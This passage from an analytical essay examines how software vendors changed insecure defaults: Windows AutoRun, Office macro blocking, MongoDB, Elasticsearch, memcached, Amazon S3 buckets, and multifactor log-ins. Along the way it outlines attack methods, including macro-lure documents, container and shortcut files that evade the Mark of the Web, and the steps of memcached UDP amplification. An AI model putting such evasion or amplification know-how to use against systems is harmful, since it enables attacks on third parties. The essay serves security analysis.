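Shostack (2011), in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*, wrote that Microsoft moved slowly because AutoRun had legitimate uses and hardware companies had raised concerns. Some of those companies used the time to add U3, which makes part of a USB drive appear to Windows as a CD, so that AutoRun still worked on it. Jerry Bryant, a manager in Microsoft's security response team, told The Register (*Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets*, 2011) that the company had waited until the industry agreed, which in effect meant waiting for f to fall.

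Microsoft also had better information about q than most vendors do. Shostack had been working out how Windows computers become infected, and the share of infected machines with malware that used AutoRun stood out. He still declined to call the change a security update, because AutoRun was working as designed and was "not a bug". Microsoft offered a tool to restore the old behaviour for customers who wanted it. For everyone else, the main loss was that Windows no longer offered to install software from a USB drive.

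### What the infection counts measure

Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reported how many infections by malware that used AutoRun the removal tool found per computer scanned. By May 2011, this rate had fallen by 59% on XP and 74% on Vista compared with 2010. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) broke the figures down by service pack and gave January 2011 as the starting point.

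| Windows version | Fall in infection rate | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| XP, all versions | 59% | 2010 | Microsoft |
| XP Service Pack 3 | 62% | January 2011 | Computerworld |
| Vista, all versions | 74% | 2010 | Microsoft |
| Vista Service Pack 1 | 68% | January 2011 | Computerworld |
| Vista Service Pack 2 | 82% | January 2011 | Computerworld |

The Register reported 1.3 million fewer infections on XP and Vista in the three months after the February update than in the three months before it. Monthly infections fell from a peak of about 1.8 million in June 2010 to just over 400,000 in May 2011. The drop from the peak somewhat overstates the update's effect, since it includes any decline in the eight months before the update.

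This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the firewall, mainly because the update changed only one thing. Infections also began to drop almost immediately after the release, with no clear downward trend beforehand. *Breaking up the Romance between Malware and Autorun* (Stewart, 2011), a Microsoft post later copied to a private blog, lists quarterly detections for the four main malware families that used AutoRun. Combined detections rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter of 2010 to 8.5 million in the third and 8.6 million in the fourth. These counts include attacks that antivirus software blocked, so they mostly measure the malware's continuing attempts to spread.

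A before-and-after comparison would be more convincing with a group of similar computers that did not get the update. Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* seems to offer one, reporting little change on XP Service Pack 2, which Microsoft no longer supported, or on Windows 7, which already had the safer default. But Windows 7 had few such infections to begin with, so the number could not have fallen much. Stewart calculated that XP users had been nearly ten times as likely to catch these worms, even though the share of users who encountered them each month was not much higher on XP (13%) than on Windows 7 (9%).

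There is another reason to doubt the claim that little changed on XP Service Pack 2. Attempted infections also fell on computers that already had Microsoft's antivirus software, which Stewart, quoted in Computerworld, compared to a reduction in second-hand smoke. Microsoft's *Windowsの自動実行機能 (Autorun) の無効化の効果について考える* (2011), a post for Japanese customers, reports that detections in the company's antivirus products for businesses fell by about 80%. Fewer infected computers meant fewer infected USB drives, which should have helped computers without the update too. Because of this spillover, subtracting the change on those computers from the change on updated ones would understate the update's effect.

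The figures have other limits. The removal tool reaches computers mainly through Windows Update, so the sample favours machines that received the change over those that never update. The same update was also followed by a 62% fall on XP Service Pack 3 but an 82% fall on Vista Service Pack 2, so something besides the default must have affected the results. The worms may have had more alternative routes into XP.

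Shostack had warned that nobody knew how many computers became infected because of AutoRun, since the malware that used it usually had other ways to spread. Microsoft later attributed 43% of the infections that its tool found in the first half of 2011 to AutoRun, 26% through USB and other removable drives and 17% through network drives. To get these figures, it divided each malware family's infections equally among all the methods the family was known to use. Because this equal split is a rough convention, the 43% can't be used to predict how many infections would disappear without AutoRun. The fall in infections after February 2011 is a better guide. Most of it was probably due to the new default, though the exact share is uncertain.

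Some of the gains did not last. In the second quarter of 2011, just after the update, Microsoft recorded a sharp rise in attacks on a flaw in how Windows displays shortcuts, which could infect a computer when the user opened a folder on a USB drive. Some of that rise may have come from attackers switching from AutoRun, although they had known about the flaw since mid-2010. Dark Reading's *Windows 7 Malware Infection Rates Soar* reported that XP's overall infection rate rose again in early 2012 after several quarters of decline, largely because of a worm called Dorkbot. IT Business Edge's *Old Malware Problem Resurfaces* describes malware that hid the real folders on a USB drive and replaced them with copies of itself, and added programs named "porn" and "sexy" and a folder called "passwords". Where AutoRun was off, this malware could still spread by USB drive, but only if someone clicked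 on it.

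## How Office came to block macros from the internet

Microsoft turned off AutoRun about three years after malware that used it became common, but it took far longer to block Office macros from the internet. Attackers released the first malicious macro in 1995, and until 2022 a user could still run a macro from the internet by clicking one button. Microsoft then removed the button, brought it back for a few weeks after customers complained, and removed it again. Many attackers had already switched to other file types by then, so the effect of blocking macros is harder to measure than the effect of turning off AutoRun.

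### What macros do for businesses and for attackers

People write most Office macros in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), a programming language built into Word, Excel and several other Office programs. IT Brew's *After some block and forth Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) gives the example of a small macro that unmerges every merged cell in a spreadsheet. Some businesses depend on much larger ones. One customer who wrote to Microsoft's forums about the block sold a financial model that ran on VBA, and another had built a company around shared Excel workbooks.

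A macro can also run without the user asking for it. In *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default*, a post for the security company Sophos, Ducklin (2022) explains that a macro with the same name as a menu command ran whenever someone chose that command. A company could use this to stop staff from printing confidential documents by mistake. A macro with a special name such as Auto_Open ran as soon as someone opened the document.

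Virus writers used both features. The first macro virus, Concept, appeared in late 1995 and spread through Word files, which then used an older macro language. Microsoft called it a "prank macro". Ducklin's *That didn't last!* (2022) explains that when someone opened an infected document, such a virus copied itself into the global template, a central file whose macros apply to every document, and from there into each clean document the user opened. Later viruses, such as Melissa in 1999, also emailed themselves to people in the victim's address book.

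Security companies spent years asking Microsoft to let customers install Office without VBA, or at least with VBA off. According to Ducklin, who admits his account is greatly simplified, Microsoft refused because users and reviewers judge software by what it does when first installed. If Office shipped with macros off, it would look like a cheap suite that had none, and competitors would benefit. The motive he describes is again market share, though he is one of Microsoft's critics.

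Microsoft made it harder for macros to copy themselves between documents, which helped end self-spreading macro viruses. Attackers responded by preparing one malicious document and emailing it to every victim. The group behind the Emotet malware, for example, usually sent Word or Excel files with macros.

Macros remained a common way into company networks in 2022, but estimates of how common vary widely. The security company Expel found that 82% of the incidents it classed as "pre-ransomware" began with either a Word macro or a zipped JavaScript file, according to IT Brew. Another company, Netskope, reported that malicious Office files made up 31% of the malware downloads it blocked. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security researcher, said macros accounted for about a quarter of ransomware entry, according to The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks on change to block Office macros, despite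 security concerns*. Expel's figure is the least useful of the three for judging macros because it includes JavaScript.

### A warning with a button

Office 2000 let users choose high, medium or low macro security. Later versions replaced these levels with a default called "Disable all macros with notification", which opened documents with macros off and showed a warning bar with an "Enable Content" button. Office 2010 added Protected View, which opens files from the internet as read-only in a restricted process, so a victim usually had to click "Enable Editing" before "Enable Content".

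Macros were therefore already off by default, but a user could turn them on with one click. Office then treated the file as a trusted document and ran its macros every time the user opened it.

From 2016, administrators could set a policy that blocked macros in files from the internet and gave employees no button to enable them. In *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection*, Microsoft urged companies to turn the policy on. Microsoft also added it to its recommended security settings but left it off by default, so, like a hardening guide, it protected only the organizations that applied it.

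Small firms and home users had particular trouble with it. They needed either a network administrator or enough knowledge to find the setting themselves, according to Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again*. Microsoft also offers these policies only in the enterprise edition of its Office subscription, not in the business edition for smaller firms. This restriction resembles the roofless railway carriages in Anderson's account of price discrimination, although Microsoft may simply regard central management as a feature for large companies.

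### Why people clicked

The warning was easy to undermine because the attacker had written the document underneath it. Ducklin describes malicious documents that told readers which button to press, often with an arrow pointing at it, and gave a believable reason. The email security company Proofpoint reports in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* that senders typically claimed recipients had to enable macros to see the content. A reader who had been told to expect a warning might well take its appearance as a sign that the instructions were right.

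Repetition weakened the warning further. People respond less to something they see often, which psychologists call habituation. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on security warnings, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures. Part of that drop is harmless, because nobody needs 15 seconds to reread a message they remember. But someone who spends two seconds on a warning is unlikely to notice that this document, unlike the earlier ones, came from a stranger.

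Brain scans show a similar decline. Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015) quotes a study in which activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. Warnings whose appearance changed held people's attention better.

Neither result establishes that people behave less safely. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence for that. It followed users for three weeks as they received permission warnings, a kind of prompt that AI agents now show their users too. Adherence to the warnings fell substantially, but much more slowly among users whose warnings kept changing their appearance.

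Office users also see many messages that have nothing to do with security. *The Fog of Warnings* reports experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings, even when people could consciously tell the two apart. An office worker may therefore have learned to dismiss the macro warning before ever seeing it.

Microsoft could have tried a warning that changed its appearance, which might have reduced habituation. But it would have done little against documents that used an arrow and a believable reason to persuade readers to enable macros, since an attentive reader can still trust the wrong person. When Microsoft announced the new default, it said it needed to make macros from the internet harder to enable.

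### How Office decides which macros to block

Microsoft tried to separate strangers' files from a company's own, because blocking every macro would have stopped work in thousands of offices. It used the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to browser downloads, email attachments and other files from untrusted places. The label includes the number of the zone the file came from. Zone 1 is the local intranet, zone 2 is trusted sites and zone 3 is the internet.

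Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* sets out what happens when a user opens a marked file that contains macros. Office goes through these checks in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. If the file is in a Trusted Location, a folder exempted from the check, Office runs the macros.
2. If the macros carry a digital signature from a publisher that the computer trusts, Office runs them.
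3. If an administrator has set a policy on macros, Office follows it.
4. If the user clicked "Enable Content" for the same file before the change, Office runs the macros.
5. Otherwise, Office blocks them.

Before 2022, the last step led to the warning bar and its button. Now the bar has only a "Learn More" button, which opens a help page. To run the macros, the user has to close the file, find it in Windows, open its Properties dialog and tick a box labelled "Unblock", which removes the mark. *Block suspicious macros in Office on Windows 10 S* shows that Microsoft had already used the same procedure in Windows 10 S, a restricted edition of Windows.

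The mark reduces f in the vendor's inequality, because only users whose macros arrive from outside without a trusted signature lose something, rather than everyone who needs macros. Any employee can still override the block one file at a time, unless the company prevents this. Ducklin expected criminals to write longer instructions, with diagrams, that led victims through the extra steps.

Other overrides cover much more than one file. If a user trusts a publisher, Office runs every macro signed with the same certificate, and the decision applies throughout Windows. If an administrator adds a website to the trusted sites, the whole site also gains permissions unrelated to Office.

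### Files that escape the mark

The block works only if Windows has marked the file as coming from the internet. Microsoft's documentation and staff describe most of the exceptions in the table, and Proofpoint describes the container files.

| How the file arrives | Why Office does not apply the new block |
|---|---|
| On a USB drive formatted with FAT32, an older file system | The drive cannot store the mark |
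| Through OneDrive's synchronisation program | Windows adds no mark |
| Through "Open in Desktop App" on OneDrive or SharePoint | Windows adds no mark |
| By email from a colleague in the same organisation | Outlook usually adds no mark |
| From a site on the trusted list | The mark records zone 2, not zone 3 |
| Inside some container files, such as an ISO disk image | The container has the mark, but the document inside does not |

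Most of these exceptions help companies keep using their own macros. They also mean that if an attacker takes over an employee's account and puts a malicious workbook in a shared folder, colleagues who open it may see only the old warning. The exceptions are also not entirely predictable. One customer found that attachments sent between colleagues usually arrived without the mark, but that some recipients of the same email got marked copies.

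The container files were more useful to outsiders. An ISO file holds the contents of a disk, and a RAR file is a compressed archive similar to a ZIP. If an attacker put a malicious spreadsheet in one of these, the victim could extract it, open it, and still see the "Enable Content" button. The attacker could also put a program in the container instead of a spreadsheet.

### The rollout and the reversal

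Microsoft delivers Office updates through several channels, and many companies choose a slow one so others find any problems first. The 6 June date in the table comes from The Stack, which recorded Microsoft's schedule before the company changed it. The July notices appear in cloudscout.one's *Microsoft Office default change* (2022), an archive of Microsoft's messages to administrators.

| Date | Event |
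|---|---|
| Early February 2022 | Microsoft announces the block |
| 12 April 2022 | The block reaches testers in the preview of the Current Channel |
| 6 June 2022 | It reaches the Current Channel itself |
| 6–7 July 2022 | Microsoft confirms that it is withdrawing the block |
| 20 July 2022 | Microsoft announces that it will resume |
| 27 July 2022 | The block returns to the Current Channel |
| 11 October 2022 | It reaches the Monthly Enterprise Channel |
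| 10 January 2023 | It reaches the Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel |

Microsoft probably began withdrawing the block before confirming that it had done so. APH Networks' *Microsoft rolls back blocking Office VBA macros by default*, which reposts a report from The Verge, dates the withdrawal to 30 June. On 6 July, Vince Hardwick, a VBA developer, asked under Microsoft's February announcement why he could no longer reproduce the block. A Microsoft employee replied that a rollback had started and apologised for the lack of advance notice. According to No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022), Microsoft had officially confirmed by 11 July that the withdrawal was temporary.

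The reversal delayed the block by about seven weeks on the Current Channel and about three months on the Monthly Enterprise Channel. It didn't delay the block on the slowest channel, which Microsoft had always planned to reach in January 2023. Customers on the slower channels were still waiting for the change in July 2022, although CyberScoop later described it as fully implemented by then.

### What customers objected to

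Many complaints concerned files that had never been on the internet. Small offices often keep shared workbooks on a file server, and if a user reached that server by its IP address instead of its name, Office treated the workbooks as untrusted. In *Security Risk* (2022), a thread on Microsoft's support forum, an anonymous user reported on 20 June that such files had no "Unblock" box and that Excel would not accept the shared drive as a Trusted Location. The user then added the location by editing the Windows registry, but Excel still blocked the macros. Another user wrote four days later that the block had stopped all work on a project with a deadline.

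Other customers could find the box but objected to using it. Binary Defense, a security company, reported that some administrators thought it too burdensome for staff to unblock downloaded documents several times a day. Software vendors worried about their clients, and one raised the problem on 30 June in *The issue with blocking internet macros by default in Office!* (2022). A Microsoft employee replied the next day that she had passed the feedback to the team.

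Some customers were angrier about the withdrawal. Hardwick had rushed to buy a digital certificate so that his customers could trust his signed macros. He had just got everything working when Microsoft withdrew the change he had bought it for. Security researchers were also dismayed. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the reversal "a terrible idea" and said she had lost count of the campaigns that used macros against civil society groups.

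On 20 July, Microsoft said only that it had updated its guidance. Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes* compared the old and new instructions for administrators and found about a thousand new words, mostly a table of ways to unblock files in different situations. It argued that Microsoft could have published the additions while leaving the block in place.

That criticism seems fair for customers who knew where to look, but the instructions, though short, were important for others. A small business with its files on a server had no obvious way to keep working until the instructions showed its administrator how to add the server to the local intranet zone. The burden per affected user, c, had been high, and Microsoft reduced it without weakening the block. It could presumably have done so before June.

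Poor instructions can also lead people to unsafe workarounds. In October 2022, after what he described as countless support requests, the owner of the business built on shared workbooks posted a solution in the same support thread. He had set Excel to trust a general OneDrive address and everything under it, deliberately leaving out the numbers that identified his own folder. The exemption appears to cover other people's OneDrive files as well as his. More than 20 readers marked the answer as helpful.

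### Fewer macros and more shortcuts

Among the email campaigns that Proofpoint's researchers analysed by hand, those with macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while those with container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Campaigns with shortcuts grew fastest, by 1,675%, from a very low base. A shortcut, or LNK file, normally opens a program or document, but an attacker can make one that runs commands.

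Dataconomy (2022) reports that monthly campaigns with VBA macros fell from just over 70 to about 21, while those with container files rose from about 70 to nearly 200. Attackers therefore added more container-file campaigns than they dropped VBA campaigns. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the older Excel 4.0 (XL4) macros and one campaign can use several kinds of file, but it gives no sign that attackers were sending less malware overall.

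Attackers' use of macros continued to decline. According to Vumetric's *No more macros?* (2023), Proofpoint had counted more than 700 campaigns with VBA macros in 2021 and almost as many with XL4 macros. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) found that the total fell by nearly 66% in 2022 and that macros "barely made an appearance" in early 2023. Using its own data, IBM's X-Force security team found that spam with VBA documents fell by 93% year over year in 2023, with almost none after late March.

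Proofpoint found that attackers kept testing different file types rather than settling on one replacement for macros, and that when one group adopted a new technique, others copied it within weeks or months. This experimenting takes up attackers' time, which is a benefit of the block even if the number of attacks stays the same.

Recipients may have gained less, because opening a disk image and clicking the shortcut inside takes about as much effort as opening a document and clicking "Enable Content". But hardly anyone emails disk images for legitimate reasons, so a company can refuse them at its mail server with little disruption, which it could never have done with all Word and Excel files. The block probably made later defences easier by pushing attackers towards rarer file types, although counts of campaigns don't show whether fewer people became infected.

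### How much of the fall the block caused

The timing casts doubt on the claim that the block caused the first 66% fall. Proofpoint's comparison ended in June 2022, when the block had been in the preview for less than three months and in the Current Channel for less than one. Slower channels did not have it at all. For most of the period, malicious VBA documents worked as well as before.

One explanation is that attackers prepared early. More than half of the 15 groups that Proofpoint saw using ISO files had started after January 2022, and at least ten groups had begun using shortcuts since February, when Microsoft announced the VBA block. However, the announcement evidently did not lead all attackers to stop using VBA immediately. VBA campaigns rose slightly in March and April, and Proofpoint could not attribute the rise to any single group. Since groups copy each other, shortcuts might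 also have spread partly because they worked well for the first groups to try them.

Microsoft had already disabled Excel 4.0 macros by default in January 2022, as Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* (2022) notes. Attackers had used these almost as often as VBA macros in 2021, so part of the fall may be due to this earlier change. That part would still result from a safer default, but not from the block on VBA macros from the internet.

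Emotet complicates the counts further. Police took its network offline in January 2021, but Proofpoint's *2023 Human Factor* (2023) reports that its operators later became the most prolific attackers in the world again. Their return probably caused a spike in XL4 macros in March 2022. In April they became less active and began to try shortcuts and Excel add-ins. The return of a large group that relied on macros should have pushed the 2022 numbers up, so the overall decline is more impressive. It also shows how much one group can move a monthly count, which is a reason to distrust comparisons between any two months.

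The evidence from 2023 is stronger. If the early fall had been temporary, some groups would probably have gone back to macros, which they knew well. Instead, two companies with separate data saw macros almost disappear once the block had reached every main update channel. The block is probably the main reason macros stayed rare. The early fall seems to have come more from a mixture of anticipation of the block, the Excel 4.0 change and imitation.

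Comparing update channels could test this more directly. Between late July 2022 and January 2023, companies on the Current Channel had the block and those on the slowest channel did not. If the block protected people, the companies that had it should have had fewer macro infections. As with AutoRun, even this test would understate the effect, because attackers who gave up macros would also have stopped sending them to companies without the block.

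### OneNote and the defaults that followed

Attackers next tried other file types, including those of OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. A OneNote page can contain other files, so attackers hid a script behind a picture of a button and asked the recipient to double-click it. IBM lists the OneNote attacks among the short-lived campaigns that followed the decline of macros. In spring 2023, Microsoft began blocking OneNote users from opening embedded files of types it considered dangerous. Microsoft took only a few months to act on OneNote, after taking more than 25 years to do something similar for macros, perhaps because far fewer businesses relied on scripts inside their notes.

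Microsoft extended the macro block to Publisher in February 2023 and Project in August 2024. As of June 2026, the block covered seven Office programs on Windows, but not Office on Macs, phones or the web. In 2025 Microsoft turned off ActiveX controls by default in its subscription version of Office. These controls are an older way of putting small programs inside documents.

The overrides also remain. In August 2026, Microsoft's *A potentially dangerous macro has been blocked* still explained to ordinary users how to unblock a file or trust a whole website. For macros without an internet mark, Office still shows the warning bar with its one-click button by default. Microsoft advises administrators to turn macros off completely for employees who do not need them, but leaves the decision to each company.

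## Databases, cloud storage and log-ins: pressure from customers and breaches

An attacker who sends out malicious macros needs somebody to open the file, but can connect directly to a database that a company has left open to the internet. dbaplus Community's *Why MongoDB Nodes Are Getting Hijacked and How to Secure Them* explains that attackers can easily find targets through scanning services such as Shodan, which list the machines that respond. No law singled out the default settings that exposed customers of databases, cloud storage and log-in systems. Most of the vendors changed these settings after attackers had exploited them, some within days and others after years.

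### MongoDB and the ransom notes

A server usually has several network interfaces. Only programs on the same machine can use the local host interface, while others connect to the office network or the internet. According to Severalnines, MongoDB, a popular open-source database, used to accept connections on all of them, so anyone could reach a server with a public address. The default installation also did not require a password for the administrator account. Paganini (2017), in *MongoDB improves security amid new wave of ransom-attacks*, considered this bad practice but not necessarily a significant risk in a traditional data centre, where firewalls protected the database. A rented cloud server may have no firewall.

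MongoDB's open default probably helped it grow. In *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features*, a post on the company's blog, Ottenheimer attributes the database's widespread adoption to users who liked how easy it was to install. A password would have added a step before a developer's first connection, and developers could easily download a competing database instead.

Around 2015, researchers at Saarland University in Germany found about 40,000 MongoDB servers that anyone could reach over the internet. In late December 2016, the security researcher Victor Gevers found a ransom note in a database that had no password, according to ITPro's *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit by ransomware* (2017). Attackers were deleting data and demanding bitcoin for its return. Trend Micro's *Hacking Groups Attack More than 20 Thousand MongoDB Databases* estimates that this first wave affected at least 40,000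 databases. That matches the Saarland count, so either few owners had closed their servers since then or new open ones had replaced them. A second wave in September 2017 hit about 26,000 servers. One group compromised 22,000 of them and demanded 0.15 bitcoin, then worth about $650, for each one.

MongoDB's packages for the most common versions of Linux had accepted only local connections by default since version 2.6.0, according to SecurityWeek. MongoDB extended this default to every form of the software in a test release in May 2017 (*Bind to localhost by default*, 2017), about five months after the ransom notes appeared and before the second wave. NetSec.news reported that the production version, 3.6, was due in December. The company's chief technology officer presented the new default at its European conference that November, and The Next Web's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database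 ransomware by default* (2017) said the ransom attacks "won't be an issue any more".

MongoDB's new default of blocking remote connections mainly protects people who never meant to accept them. Anyone who runs the application and the database on different machines needs remote connections, and MongoDB told developers they could restore them with a single start-up option. It asked developers to go through a security checklist first, which would help them turn on the other protections, but an administrator who skipped the checklist could still put a database without a password on the internet.

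The new default also didn't protect servers that nobody updated, because it came only with a new version. Trend Micro wrote that the victims ran with default settings, while MongoDB blamed misconfigured and unmaintained installations. Both descriptions fit a server that someone set up with an old version and then forgot. Ayende's *Database security and defaults* imagines how such servers come about. A manager might give someone the credentials and ask them to get the database running, or a team might decide to use its development servers for production as well.

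Counts of exposed MongoDB servers from after the change are too unreliable to measure a trend. The dbaplus article, an undated repost, gives more than 50,000, and LogNroll's *MongoDB Binding Vulnerability*, a vendor's blog post, gives over 200,000. Both are higher than the 40,000 of 2015, so there is no sign that the new default reduced the total. It may still have reduced the share of MongoDB servers that are exposed, since there are probably many more MongoDB servers now.

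### Elasticsearch and the price of a password

Companies use Elasticsearch to search their own documents and records. Its vendor, Elastic, used to require a paid Gold subscription to encrypt network traffic, set up user accounts and control what each user could read. Users of the free edition could put a firewall in front of their data, but they could not use Elastic's own tools to require a password. Elastic made the security features free in versions 6.8.0 and 7.1.0.

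A vendor cannot turn on a protection for everyone while it withholds that protection from free users to get other customers to pay. Elastic had to stop charging for its basic security features before it could turn them on by default. It continued to charge for single sign-on, which lets employees use their company log-in, and for permissions on individual fields and documents. Large companies are the most likely to want those features, so Elastic could protect its free users and still have something to sell.

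The free features remained off until version 8.0. Elastic's *Getting started with security enabled by default in three easy steps* (2021) explains why the company then turned them on. Elastic wrote that it had seen the same pattern "too many times". People build a prototype on a local network with sample data and see no need to secure it, but then the project becomes popular and the prototype becomes the real system, when nobody is thinking about security.

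In its announcement of version 8.0, Elastic also promised that customers who ran the software on their own machines would have almost nothing to configure. If customers had had to create encryption certificates by hand, many would presumably have looked for the setting that turned security off. Elastic's change went further than MongoDB's because it covered passwords and encryption as well as who could connect.

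### memcached and victims who were not users

A careless owner of a MongoDB server loses his own data, but owners of exposed memcached servers hardly suffered. Memcached is a free program that keeps frequently used data in memory so that websites load faster. Attackers used the exposed servers to flood other people's sites with traffic. The best-known target, in 2018, was GitHub, where programmers store and share code.

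The attack relied on UDP, a method of sending data in which the recipient never has to agree to receive it. memcached describes the steps:

1. The attacker stores a large item on an exposed memcached server.
2. The attacker requests the item, but forges the request so that it appears to come from the victim's address.
3. The server sends the large item to the victim.
4. The victim's server or network cannot process all the data, and legitimate users can no longer get through.

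Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-1000115* cites reports that the reply could be 50,000 times as large as the request. At that ratio, a 20-byte request would send the victim a megabyte.

The maintainers turned UDP off by default within days of the first reports, although on the economic argument this default should have been especially hard to change, because strangers bore almost all of the loss. *New Active Exploit* (Satchell, 2018) quotes the message attached to the change. It mentions the attacks and explains that UDP had been much more popular many years earlier, when the alternative, TCP, put a relatively heavy load on servers with many clients. The maintainer who wrote the message was not aware of many recent UDP users.

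In the vendor's inequality, s was close to zero, but so was f, so even a small reason was enough. That reason need not have been financial. The maintainers gave the software away, and they may have disliked seeing attackers use it to knock websites offline. Their reputation among programmers was also at stake, though the message does not mention it.

Linux distributors then had to decide what to do about copies of memcached already installed. Ubuntu's memcached accepted only local connections by default, so it was safe unless an administrator had changed that setting. Beattie (2018) nevertheless prepared an Ubuntu update on 2 March that disabled UDP and documented how to re-enable it, and Ubuntu's *memcached should disable UDP by default* shows that the fix also went to three older releases. Red Hat acknowledged that attackers could abuse its default configuration if the server was reachable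 from the internet. *CVE-2018-1000115 memcached* (Red Hat, 2018) directed customers to instructions for securing memcached themselves, which protected only those who followed them.

The maintainers' decision helped again in October 2020, when they fixed a flaw that let attackers crash memcached remotely through UDP. Most users should have had little exposure because UDP had been off by default for years (memcached, 2020).

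### Public buckets on Amazon S3

Amazon S3 stores other companies' files in containers called buckets. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, told its customers in China that buckets "are and always have been private by default" (AWS, 2022). When strangers could read a bucket, the customer had opened it, either on purpose (to publish a website's images, for example) or through a mistake in the access rules.

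AWS therefore added a second safeguard in 2018, Block Public Access, which overrides any permission that would make a bucket public. According to AWS's help pages, two of its four settings refuse new rules that grant public access but leave existing rules in force, while the other two also cover existing rules. An owner who wants a public bucket has to turn off the block and then grant access, so a single mistake no longer exposes one.

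At first, AWS applied the block by default only to buckets that customers created on its website, not to those they created through scripts and other programs. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced in December 2022 that the block would apply to all new buckets. AWS began making the change on 5 April 2023, and AWS (2023) confirmed by 28 April that it was in place in every region.

The most likely reason for the gap of more than four years is the disruption to customers with automated systems. Someone who creates a bucket on the website can see the setting and turn it off, but a script that creates a bucket and then makes it public would fail, and there might be nobody available who knows how to fix it. In an email that a user copied into the forum thread *April 2023 Amazon S3 will change the default security configuration*, AWS told customers that most uses of S3 needed no public access,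 but warned that some customers would have to update their scripts and templates.

AWS left existing buckets as they were. A bucket that a company had made public by mistake in 2017 stayed public until somebody noticed. A storage provider can see which buckets are public, but it cannot easily tell a leaked customer list from a catalogue the owner means to publish. Making them all private would have broken many websites.

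### Microsoft and Google add a second factor

For years, Microsoft and Google left it to users to turn on multifactor authentication (MFA), such as a tap on their phone after entering a password. Later the companies began turning it on for them.

Microsoft's "security defaults" are a bundle of settings that require multi-factor authentication and block older programs that don't support it. They apply to a whole tenant, Microsoft's term for the separate area in which an organisation manages its accounts. Practical 365's *Need for Protection (and Good Security Defaults) Evident in the Cloud* dates their start for new tenants to October 2019. In May 2022, Microsoft began extending them to older tenants whose administrators had never changed a security setting, and expected this to protect 60 million more accounts.

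This choice of tenants kept disruption low, because an organisation that had never touched its security settings was unlikely to have arrangements that the new settings would break. It was also unlikely to turn on MFA on its own, and Microsoft observed that many organisations did not know the feature existed.

Early in the programme, Microsoft enabled the bundle for more than 60,000 new tenants, and only a few hundred organisations opted out, mostly to use a more flexible Microsoft product for the same purpose. The company later claimed that 94% of 20 million customers on free tenants kept the protections. One reason may be that the bundle does not interrupt people often. According to HKCERT's *Microsoft to force better security defaults for all Azure AD tenants*, most users face the extra check mainly when they log in from a new device or app.

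Microsoft reported that organisations with security defaults "experience 80 percent less compromise than the overall tenant population". This is not a controlled comparison. The overall population includes the protected tenants, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. If half of all tenants had the defaults, for example, the protected half would suffer 89% less compromise than the other half. But many protected tenants were newer, and they may have been smaller, with fewer accounts for attackers to try, which would make the defaults look more effective than they are.

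Microsoft's *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (2022) states that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts don't have MFA. HKCERT, like many others, misread this as meaning that MFA prevents more than 99.9% of attacks. The two claims would be close only if many accounts had MFA. The table shows what Microsoft's figure implies about an account's risk at different rates of MFA use.

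| Share of all accounts with MFA | Share of hacked accounts with MFA | How much lower the risk is with MFA |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

In the last row, only 0.1% of accounts have MFA, so Microsoft would find that 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked it even if MFA gave no protection. MFA was certainly more common than that, so it does protect accounts, but people who turn it on voluntarily are probably also more careful with their passwords, which may explain part of the difference.

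Google moved faster with its existing users. In 2021 it planned to automatically enrol another 150 million people in two-step verification (its name for MFA) by the end of the year and to require it for 2 million YouTube creators, according to Google's *Making sign-in safer and more convenient*. It met both targets, and Google's *Making you safer with 2SV* reported a 50% decrease in compromised accounts.

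Google seems to have compared accounts enrolled in 2FA with those that were not. SC Media wrote that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled ones, and 9to5Google quotes Google's own words, "compared to those not enrolled". Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* instead described a drop among enrolled users, which suggests a comparison over time. Comparing enrolled and unenrolled accounts has a similar weakness to Microsoft's figure, because someone with a phone linked to an active account may differ in other ways from someone without one. Google did not disclose how many accounts attackers had compromised.

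Google's 50% and Microsoft's 80% don't show which programme worked better, because Google counted personal accounts and Microsoft counted organisations, each against a different comparison group. Both companies had an interest in reporting a large number, and no outsider has checked either figure. Still, halving compromises across 150 million accounts is a large benefit, even if the true effect is somewhat smaller.

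### Snowflake after the 2024 breaches

Snowflake hosts large databases that companies use for analysis. It supported multi-factor authentication (MFA) but left the choice to individual users, and a customer's administrators could not require it. A specialist quoted in ITPro's *With hundreds of Snowflake credentials published on the dark web* pointed out that most vendors of online business software let an administrator force all employees to use MFA.

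From April 2024, a criminal group used stolen passwords to log in to Snowflake customers' databases. Malware had taken the passwords from computers that did not belong to Snowflake, according to an investigation by the security company Mandiant reported in SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. Some of the passwords were several years old and still worked. About 165 organisations were potentially exposed, according to CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says*. The group stole records and extorted their owners, earning more than $2 million according to an estimate in Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach*.

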